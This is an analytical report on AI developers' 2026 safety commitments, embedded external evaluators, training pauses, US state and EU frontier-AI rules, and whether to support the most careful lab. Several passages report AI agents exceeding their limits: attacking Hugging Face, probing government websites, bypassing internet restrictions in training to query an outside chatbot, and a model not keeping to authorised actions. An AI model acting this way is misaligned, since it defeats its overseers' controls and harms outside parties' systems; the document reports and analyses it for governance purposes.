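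- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They are looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. They can't publish what they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run to date that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. It will set its own priorities within that run.
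- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's evaluators without prior approval, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's statement an "awkward overpromise", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak had a dispute with OpenAI, but he had also been its technical contact for the outside investigation of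 the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Whether this counts as progress depends on the baseline. A year earlier, the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, and can tell readers if those redactions affected its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI has therefore improved on its earlier practice, but it falls short of both Altman's pledge and Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, similarly welcomes the programme but insists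 that it doesn't meet the pledge.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise quickly because making the promise required little of it. Matching the practice meant exposing trade secrets, and Reuters had reported in October that both companies sought significant power over what reviewers could publish. If OpenAI's narrower terms become the accepted meaning of "embedded assessment", Anthropic could reduce its own offer and still look like the leader. METR proposed a fixed alternative on 14 October, under which developers would allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose limits on access.

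### Pauses after the pause commitments had weakened

Two of the four companies that had weakened or withdrawn their pause promises paused some of their work anyway in August and September 2026.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* later confirmed that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI went further and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it also shelved the October release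 of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

These costly decisions are good evidence that a company can show restraint without firmly promising it. They also count against the assumption that a company that loosens its commitments will immediately behave worse. OpenAI's remaining promises may have played some part. Its framework still had a condition for halting at the highest danger level, and in early August the company had said it could not rule out that Astra would reach that level.

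But most of the pauses in 2026 came after the companies' agents had reached other organisations' systems. Anthropic's 2023 promise was meant to stop training before anything like that happened. OpenAI came closer to that idea when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because it acted on its own tests before the public could use the model. Anthropic's decision in April to restrict Mythos was also closer.

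The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI said in September that it would restart training once it was confident in additional safeguards. That gave outsiders no test to apply, so they may give the company credit for pausing without knowing whether the pause was long enough.

### Rivals, incidents and regulators as causes

Altman's pledge is the clearest case of a developer responding to a rival. He made it in response to Amodei's pledge the same weekend and repeated its central phrase. But Amodei's pledge doesn't fully explain his, because Altman said pacing had been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks.

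An incident at one company can also prompt another to propose higher standards. Amodei said he made his September proposals because AI was advancing much faster and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack "had happened to them". This kind of comparison is useful because it treats a rival's failure as a warning about a company's own systems, whereas a company that took the same failure as proof of its superiority would learn nothing from it.

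The training pauses also followed incidents. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) linked the September pause to an agent that bypassed internet restrictions during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to its own models' behaviour. It said it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards when it acted, so it wasn't copying a more careful rival.

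Government pressure probably helped turn the evaluator pledge into a programme. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had agreed in September to independent assessment of their safety controls. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord is voluntary and was easier to satisfy than the pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI that week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit is unlikely to have prompted the programme, since Transluce had published its agreement on 13 November, but OpenAI had been under official scrutiny for months.

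All these causes operated within a few weeks, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But the order of events suggests that a leader's example works best when something else has already made the old conduct embarrassing. Anthropic had advocated a race to the top for years, yet OpenAI promised employee-like access only after its agents had attacked another company.

In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development, and wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps in that direction. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI published data the same month on how its models' perplexity had changed over time, which gives outsiders one more measure of its pace. Transluce's evaluators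 are due to start in early December, and OpenAI has agreed to aim for a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details.

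## Fixed standards for AI developers and how they can weaken

A fixed standard for AI developers could come from a company's earlier promise, a law, a numerical limit on risk, or a written safety argument that outsiders judge. None of these has to depend on what rivals do. But each can weaken, because a company can rewrite its promise, legislators can amend a law, and assessors can start accepting poorer evidence.

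### A company's own dated promise

A promise published on a known date is the easiest standard to apply, because anyone can compare it with the company's current policy and conduct without estimating any risk. A company that falls short usually loses only some of its reputation, though employees who joined because of the promise may also leave.

A company can lower its own written standard by amending the text, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. It can also leave the text alone but read it more narrowly, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with its misalignment safeguards, or decide that a product falls outside it, as Google did when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. Outsiders can counter an amendment by keeping the old version, but a narrow reading is harder to counter because the company can always claim that it never meant anything more.

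Judging companies only by whether they kept their promises also favors those that promised least, because they have a lower standard to meet. DeepSeek, for example, did not sign the Seoul commitments, so it has fewer promises to break than Anthropic.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), turns some of these promises into legal duties. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

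SB 53 sets no level of safety that a company's framework has to reach. The company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and it may weaken them if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change, so it could start using a weaker policy before the public sees it. Anthropic's 2024 policy, by contrast, required the company to publish changes before they took effect. Anthropic and Meta loosened their pause promises in 2026, while SB 53 was in force, and nothing in the law prevented them.

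Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks may also encourage them to write vague ones. A company can nearly always argue that it kept a promise to use "appropriate" filters, but not if it promised to block 99% of dangerous requests and blocked fewer.

SB 53 is stricter about reporting. A company must publish its safety report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" covers making the model available to others for use, so a company could not postpone the report by calling a public release experimental.

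The law also uses something close to a pre-AI baseline. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a company can't discount a danger just because a rival's model gives the same help.

Other parts of California's law rely on comparisons within the industry. A company's framework must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models at the leading edge. If legislators raised the computing threshold as the industry advanced, some of today's models could fall outside the law while remaining just as dangerous.

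California had considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". Before passing SB 53, legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

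New York made a similar change. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set an absolute standard. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act did not define "unreasonable", so courts would have had to decide what level of risk was too high.

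Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor reached a compromise. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text "dials back developer requirements" after pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and, in March 2026, the amendment that replaced it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

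The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* from the New York State Senate dropped the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Like California's SB 53, it requires companies to publish and follow their own frameworks. It is stricter than SB 53 in some respects, since companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new state office will oversee the companies.

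Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, has tried to restore a minimum standard. His 2026 bill in the New York State Senate would require the new office to write standards by July 2028 that "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review them every year. The office would have to consider industry best practices but would not have to follow them. Another of his bills concerns outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks.

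Illinois already requires such checks under SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states. The bill had passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, which might rule out firms with close business ties to the companies they audit. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

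The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its framework and reporting duties, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the invented example, Alder could write a framework that required a protection level of only 55, follow it and pass the audit, even though its models needed 90. The audit makes a company's practice much easier to verify but doesn't require the company to commit to stronger protection.

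A yearly audit also does not check a particular model before release, so it could approve a company's procedures months after the public started using a dangerous model. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before deployment would effectively reduce that risk.

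### The European code

The European Union comes closer to requiring a level of safety. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of developers.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to specify what risk they will accept, introduce safeguards that keep the risk within that limit, and decide whether to proceed on that basis. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the requirement as "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, each signatory chooses its own acceptable level, though it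 must do so in advance. Fixing the level in advance stops a company from testing a model first and then deciding that whatever it found was acceptable, but the company can still choose a lenient limit.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* relaxes some requirements for models judged "similarly safe or safer" by comparison with another model. Signatories normally need independent outsiders to evaluate a model, but they can claim an exemption if it is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, which they establish partly through comparable benchmark results. They also don't have to publish summaries of their safety documents for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

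These exemptions save effort when a company makes a small change to a well-tested model. They also resemble the American rules for medical devices. If each exempt model could serve as the reference for the next, small differences could add up as they did with the hip implants. Requiring a full assessment of every reference model would prevent this, as long as the benchmarks captured the relevant dangers.

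The code also expects signatories to use safeguards that are often at least as good as the state of the art. It treats the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond ordinary best practice. This standard is relative, but companies can't lower it simply by all doing less. It could still fall short of what the models require if nobody has invented an adequate safeguard.

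| Rule | Required level of safety | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None; the company writes its own framework | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, original RAISE Act | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | None required | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | None; the company writes its own framework | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
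| Illinois, SB 315 | None; the company writes its own framework | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Acceptable risk, at a level the company sets in advance | Independent evaluation, with exemptions | None in the code; the AI Act has its own fines |

### Enforcement and the White House accord

There has been little time to enforce any of these rules. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same month, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

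California has had the most time, but the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 remains unproven. The claims in the state's lawsuit against the company are also unproven, though that case may clarify how strictly courts will treat developers.

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. These procedures do not set a level of safety for the companies to meet. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI's assessment programme is some evidence that the accord can affect what companies do, at least while the president is paying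 attention to it.

### When a whole industry is careless

Courts can also set a minimum standard through negligence law, after someone has been harmed. The American decision in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) makes it harder for a company to defend itself by pleading common practice.

In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York. Each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Weather broadcasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter. Neither the T.J. Hooper nor the Montrose had a working radio. Their owner had not supplied radios, and only one company on the coast regularly equipped its tugs with them.

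Judge Learned Hand nevertheless held the tugs responsible. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and would have brought the warning. He accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts, not the industry, decide what care the law requires. Strictly, Hand ruled that the tugs were unseaworthy, but lawyers cite the case for a general principle of negligence.

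In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed the idea as a formula. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, a person is negligent to omit the precaution when:

B < P × L

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. Its expected benefit is 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, so omitting it would be negligent by this test even if no AI company used it. If one rival did use it, the injured party could cite that rival as proof that the safeguard was practical, and comparison between companies would then help enforce the higher standard.

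Common practice would still be evidence in the company's favour, and in some fields, notably medicine, American courts have traditionally given it much more weight. A plaintiff would also have to prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. Following SB 53 would not by itself protect the company, because the law does not remove duties under other laws.

Negligence law is a poor defence against the worst risks because it mostly works after the harm is done, and no court would be left to hear a case after human extinction. A company with $20 billion can't compensate people for $100 billion in damage, and the possibility of a lawsuit deters it less once the likely harm exceeds what it could pay.

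### A numerical limit on risk

A regulator could instead limit the probability of a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. An AI version might allow each developer a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a defined catastrophe. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and a developer over the limit would have to add safeguards or wait.

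A fixed limit on each developer's risk protects the public less as the number of developers grows. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, nine independent developers at the limit would create a total risk of about 9 in 10,000 a year, and thirty would create about 30 in 10,000. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the total risk and dividing it among the developers. The limit could also weaken if a developer met it only on paper, by choosing more optimistic assumptions.

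The main objection to numerical limits is that the risk is hard to measure. By a statistical rule of thumb, it takes about 3n trials without an event to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in n trials. Showing from experience alone that a developer's rate of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 per year would therefore take about 30,000 years of operation without one, or more than 3,000 years for nine developers combined.

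Assessors would instead have to build an estimate from parts, such as the chance that someone attempts an attack, that the model gives useful help, that the safeguards fail, and that the attack succeeds. If each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. With an estimate of 1 in 100,000, apparently well within the limit, the true risk could be as high as about 1 in 1,200.

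An uncertain estimate can still show that a developer is over the limit. If the assessors' central estimate is 1 in 100, dividing it by 81 gives 1 in 8,100, which is still over the limit, so the developer fails even on the most favourable assumptions. In less clear cases, a regulator could turn the limit into rules that testers can check, such as the hypothetical filter requirement in SaferAI's method. It could also require a developer that couldn't rule out a breach to wait.

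### A safety argument that outsiders judge

Engineers in several dangerous industries have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator writes the safety case and can't run the installation until a regulator accepts it.

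This approach suits AI because it doesn't require a single number or a fixed list of safeguards. A developer might argue that its model is incapable of serious harm, that its controls would stop the model from causing such harm, or that the model can be trusted. Outsiders then look for gaps in the evidence, but the standard fails if the argument becomes a formality.

The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. They treated the work as paperwork and missed serious dangers. NASA's managers had made a similar mistake when they were reassured by earlier shuttle flights.

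The standard can also weaken if a company chooses a sympathetic assessor, hides the most important evidence, or reuses an old argument for a more capable model. It can weaken, too, if the burden of proof shifts. A safety case requires the company to show that its model is safe. If assessors instead approve any model they can't show is dangerous, poor tests will help the company by missing dangers.

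Anthropic's risk reports have some features of a safety case. When METR found the evidence in one of them inadequate, it could only publish its criticism, whereas a regulator could have withheld permission until Anthropic supplied better evidence.

### Rules that go stale and bars that nobody meets

Critics also object that fixed rules go out of date. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is an example. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations one year would need only 0.4 × 10²⁶ the next, and a company could then build an equally dangerous model that the law didn't cover. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's text that models behind the frontier may later pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

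A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring a fixed level of protection and leaving the method open. A limit on the chance of theft would stay relevant longer than a list of security products. Rules can also require regular review, as Gounardes's bill does. The review should compare the rule with what models can now do. If reviewers consider only what companies now find practical, the standard could become relative again without any change in the law's wording.

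A standard can also be so strict that everyone ignores it. Something similar happened before 1990, when US regulators hardly applied the law on toxic air pollution. If no AI developer could meet a new standard, a government might exempt all of them, especially if it feared falling behind another country.

This is a serious objection to demanding full compliance immediately, but not to measuring the shortfall. A regulator could publish how far each developer falls short of the standard, set dates for closing the gap, and restrict the most dangerous models until then. Any exemption could have an expiry date and published reasons. Lowering the standard until someone meets it would raise reported compliance without making the models safer.

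### Three developers' promises in one table

Keeping a record of dated promises requires no new law or risk estimate. The table lists two promises by each of three companies and the status of each promise in November 2026. The last column uses the companies' own reports of what their models can do.

| Developer | Promise and date | Status | Capability change since the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if safeguards aren't ready | Replaced in February 2026 by promises that depend on rivals | From a model below its ASL-3 danger level to one it restricted because of its hacking ability |
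| Anthropic | September 2026: give outside evaluators employee-like access | Kept with METR since October 2026 | Too recent to compare |
| OpenAI | 2023: deploy only models with medium or lower risk after safeguards | Replaced in April 2025 | A model reached the highest danger rating for cyberattacks in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | September 2026: match Anthropic's access for evaluators | Weakened in November 2026 | Too recent to compare |
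| Google DeepMind | May 2024: pause in certain circumstances | Weakened in February 2025, dropped by that September | A model reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: publish a safety framework by early 2025 | Kept | As above |

The AI Safety Index ranked these companies first, second and third in both December 2025 and July 2026. Someone who saw only the rankings would have noticed no change. The table shows that none of the three still has its original promise about withholding or pausing dangerous models, and that each has reported more dangerous capabilities since making it.

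The marks require some judgement. The "dropped" mark for Google DeepMind follows the Future of Life Institute's reading, which is stricter than METR's. Someone could also mark Anthropic's pledge on evaluators as only partly kept, because Anthropic's other partners have less freedom than METR. But readers can check each mark against a dated text, which they can't do when a reviewer's grade changes.

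Six promises are too few to judge a company's overall record, and the table does not directly measure protection. Still, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can keep the promises that survived, to admit an evaluator or publish a framework, without ever delaying a model, while the promises that all three companies changed could have forced them to wait.

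## Whether being the safest developer is enough to earn support

A researcher with several job offers, an investor, a business buying an AI service and an official awarding a contract face the same choice. They can support the most careful developer because it is better than its rivals, or withhold support because even that developer falls short of what they consider acceptable. Two researchers who think AI could end humanity made different choices about Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith joined the company in late 2025, and Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026.

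### The case for supporting the most careful developer

The comparative argument assumes that someone will build very powerful AI no matter what any one supporter does. If that is true, a supporter can affect only who builds it and how carefully, so moving staff, money and customers to a more careful developer lowers the risk.

Carlsmith defends a version of this argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He left a large charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He writes that a company at the frontier can study the most capable models and share the results, show the public examples of dangerous model behavior, and use its expertise to push for good regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefits outweigh the harm it does by speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines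 it without Anthropic.

Carlsmith is less sure of this than he would like to be. He points out that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic acting well even when that would severely damage its business.

Amodei argues that the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and hold back their models, and he objects to treating it as fixed. He concludes that when many organisations can build powerful AI, it matters a great deal how each one does it. He has also argued that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

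### The case against

Coxon had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts accusing both companies of recklessness reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. In NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he says people at Anthropic continue because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He considers this a gamble that a private company shouldn't take.

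Every developer can reason this way, including those that are wrong about themselves. Suppose three developers each have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, but each believes its own risk is 20%. Each joins the race to stop rivals it considers less careful from winning. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, compared with 30% if only one developer had built the technology.

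Coxon's resignation is better evidence about incentives than about misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and he had worked there for only four months. He worried that pressure to race would make the company cut corners later. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left before any of his equity vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

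Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, largely agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He and Coxon therefore disagree more about whether to keep working on AI at Anthropic than about how dangerous it is.

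Support can also lend a company legitimacy it hasn't earned. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum discussion, summarizes a post in which Mikhail Samin argues that Anthropic's leaders have quietly walked back safety commitments and lobbied against strong regulation. He concludes that employees and recruits should treat Anthropic much like any other company in the AI race. Carlsmith accepts that people may read his move to Anthropic as a stronger endorsement than he intends, and he published his disagreements with the company partly to prevent this.

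Critics also object that supporting whichever developer is safest rewards a developer for being only slightly safer than the rest. If supporters always choose the developer with the lowest risk, and the nearest rival's risk is 30%, a developer keeps their support at 29% as easily as at 20%.

### A 20% risk, a 30% risk and a 1% bar

Suppose developer A has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds powerful AI, developer B has a 30% chance, and society should accept at most 1%. A is safer than B, but its risk is still 20 times the acceptable maximum. Whether supporting A reduces the danger depends on what the support changes.

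If only one of the two will build the technology, support can help A replace B. Let p be the probability that A is the one:

risk = 0.2p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 − 0.1p

A supporter who raises p from 50% to 51% lowers the risk from 25% to 24.9%. That is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it is a lot for one person to take off the risk of a global catastrophe.

If support instead adds A to a race that B will continue anyway, both developers build the technology and either can cause the catastrophe. If their risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%, up from 30% with B alone. A might still make up for this by setting an example that makes B more careful, but B's risk would have to fall from 30% to 12.5% to bring the total back to 30%.

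The result changes again if the first developer to build the technology determines the outcome. If A and B are equally likely to be first, the risk is 25%, so A's entry helps. But if competition makes both hurry and raises each one's risk by more than 5 percentage points, A's entry does harm.

| Effect of supporting A | Risk without support | Risk with support |
|---|---|---|
| A replaces B | 30% | 20% |
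| A joins B, and either can cause the catastrophe | 30% | 44% |
| A joins B, and the first to finish decides the outcome | 30% | 25%, plus any effect of hurrying |

If a government or an agreement can stop both A and B, the risk from them falls to zero and neither deserves support for building the technology. But if a third developer with a 40% risk then builds it instead, the world is worse off than if A or B had built it, so a halt has to cover everyone who could take their place.

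The row of the table that fits best depends on the kind of supporter. A customer who switches developers moves revenue from B to A, which is close to replacement. An investor who supplies new money mostly helps A join the race. An engineer who moves from B to A weakens B, but one who leaves a government agency or a nonprofit for A weakens outside oversight. Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic may already employ too much of the AI safety community's talent, and that his own move adds to the problem. Officials have the least reason to rely on comparisons between developers, because they can help set a standard for all of them.

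The 20% and 30% are also not fixed. Amodei's argument implies that A could use its supporters' money and talent to reduce its risk, although it would need a twentyfold reduction to meet the bar. Coxon's argument implies that competition could raise the risk. A supporter therefore has to estimate how careful A will be when it builds the dangerous system, which may be years after the supporter joined or invested.

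### Where the two standards conflict

Comparing developers can show which of them should build the technology if one of them will, but judging whether any of them should requires an absolute standard. Someone can prefer one developer to another and, without contradiction, want both to stop. Carlsmith holds roughly this position. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company, including Anthropic, to develop superintelligence with today's knowledge. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that someone else might do it anyway.

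The two standards conflict when supporting A makes it harder to stop both. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a halt if nobody supports A, and B builds the technology otherwise. The risk is 0.6 × 30%, or 18%. Now suppose support lets A replace B, but officials decide a halt is unnecessary because of A's good reputation, and the chance of a halt drops to 10%. The risk is 0.9 × 20%, which is also 18%. Any larger drop would make supporting A harmful, even though A is safer than B. If A instead used its influence to raise the chance of a halt to 50%, the risk would be 10%.

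A developer's political conduct can therefore matter as much as its safeguards. If Samin is right about Anthropic's lobbying, supporting the company is much less useful than its safety record alone suggests. But support may make a halt more likely if, as Carlsmith argues, companies can promote restraint from within by sharing evidence of danger and backing regulation.

Joint restraint looked more achievable in 2026 than before. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on a petition whose signatories included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories acknowledged that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders said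 he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each participant does better by continuing, whether or not the others stop, but all would prefer that everyone stop. Carlsmith doubts that every AI developer is in this position, because some say they would continue even if the rest agreed to stop. A voluntary agreement would not be enough to stop those developers, so someone would have to enforce it.

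Amodei's proposals would slow development without halting it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but some of the coordination he wants among companies faces legal obstacles and needs government help. In the example, a slowdown that cut A's risk from 20% to 10% would be a large gain but still leave the risk far above the bar.

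The standards also conflict for people who treat the bar as a limit on their own conduct. Some critics of Anthropic hold that nobody should help build something with a large chance of killing everyone, even if refusing means a worse builder takes over. Defenders reply that with so much at stake, people should do whatever makes extinction least likely. The critics answer that a firm rule leads to better consequences anyway, because people in a race are poor judges of whether they are the careful ones. The example can't settle this dispute because it covers only outcomes, but it shows how much the defenders' case depends on accurate estimates.

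### Support with written conditions

Someone who accepts the comparative argument can still make their support conditional. They write down in advance what the developer must do, which dated text or fixed measure will decide whether it has done so, and when they will withdraw support. The developer then can't keep that support just by staying ahead of its rivals.

Requiring A's risk to be below 1% would rule out support immediately, so a supporter willing to start at 20% needs a schedule for reducing it. If A had to halve its risk every year, it would reach 1.25% after four years and fall below 1% in the fifth. To write the schedule, the supporter would also have to state how much risk they are accepting in the meantime.

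Because nobody can measure such a risk precisely, workable conditions have to refer to events that outsiders can observe. These are invented examples:

| Supporter | Condition | Response if the developer breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Outside evaluators keep the access they had in October 2026 | Resign within 60 days and say why |
| Investor | The developer publishes a safety report with every major model | Provide no more money |
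| Customer | The developer keeps its September 2026 safeguards against misuse | Stop buying upgrades |
| Official | An independent assessor finds the safeguards adequate before release | Suspend the contract until it does |

How a supporter responds when a developer fails to meet a condition matters as much as the condition itself. A customer who punishes A by moving to B may increase the danger, so it could be better to buy less AI or keep using an older model. The supporter also has to tell the developer about the condition beforehand, or the developer has no reason to behave differently. One employee's threat to leave may have little effect, but a large company would find it hard to ignore the same threat from a hundred of its researchers.

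### Whether supporters keep their conditions

Supporters can lower their standards for the same reasons companies do. They make friends at the company, come to depend on the salary, or decide the latest change isn't important enough to leave over.

Money is the most obvious pressure. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's post *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking equity when his own work might show that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see the equity lose value, but he recognised that some distorting incentive would remain. Refusing the equity would reduce that incentive further.

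Unwritten conditions are particularly easy to abandon. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. The company now does push it. He distinguishes breaking a promise from giving up a sincere reluctance. Without a written agreement, investors who felt misled had little to hold the company to, and those who stayed could tell themselves that it had promised nothing.

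A written condition can also turn out to be a bad one. Karnofsky's argument that companies can't foresee which commitments will be wise applies to their supporters too. An employee who had promised to leave if Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause would have had to resign in February 2026, but in August the company paused some of its riskier training anyway. The employee might have regretted leaving if they cared mainly about conduct, but would have had good reason to go if they wanted a promise they could rely on.

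Supporters can revise their conditions without making them meaningless. They can give a copy of the conditions to someone outside the company, let that person judge whether the developer has broken one, and publish any change with reasons before it takes effect. New evidence that a safeguard doesn't work is a good reason to revise a condition that requires it, but the developer's failure to provide the safeguard isn't.

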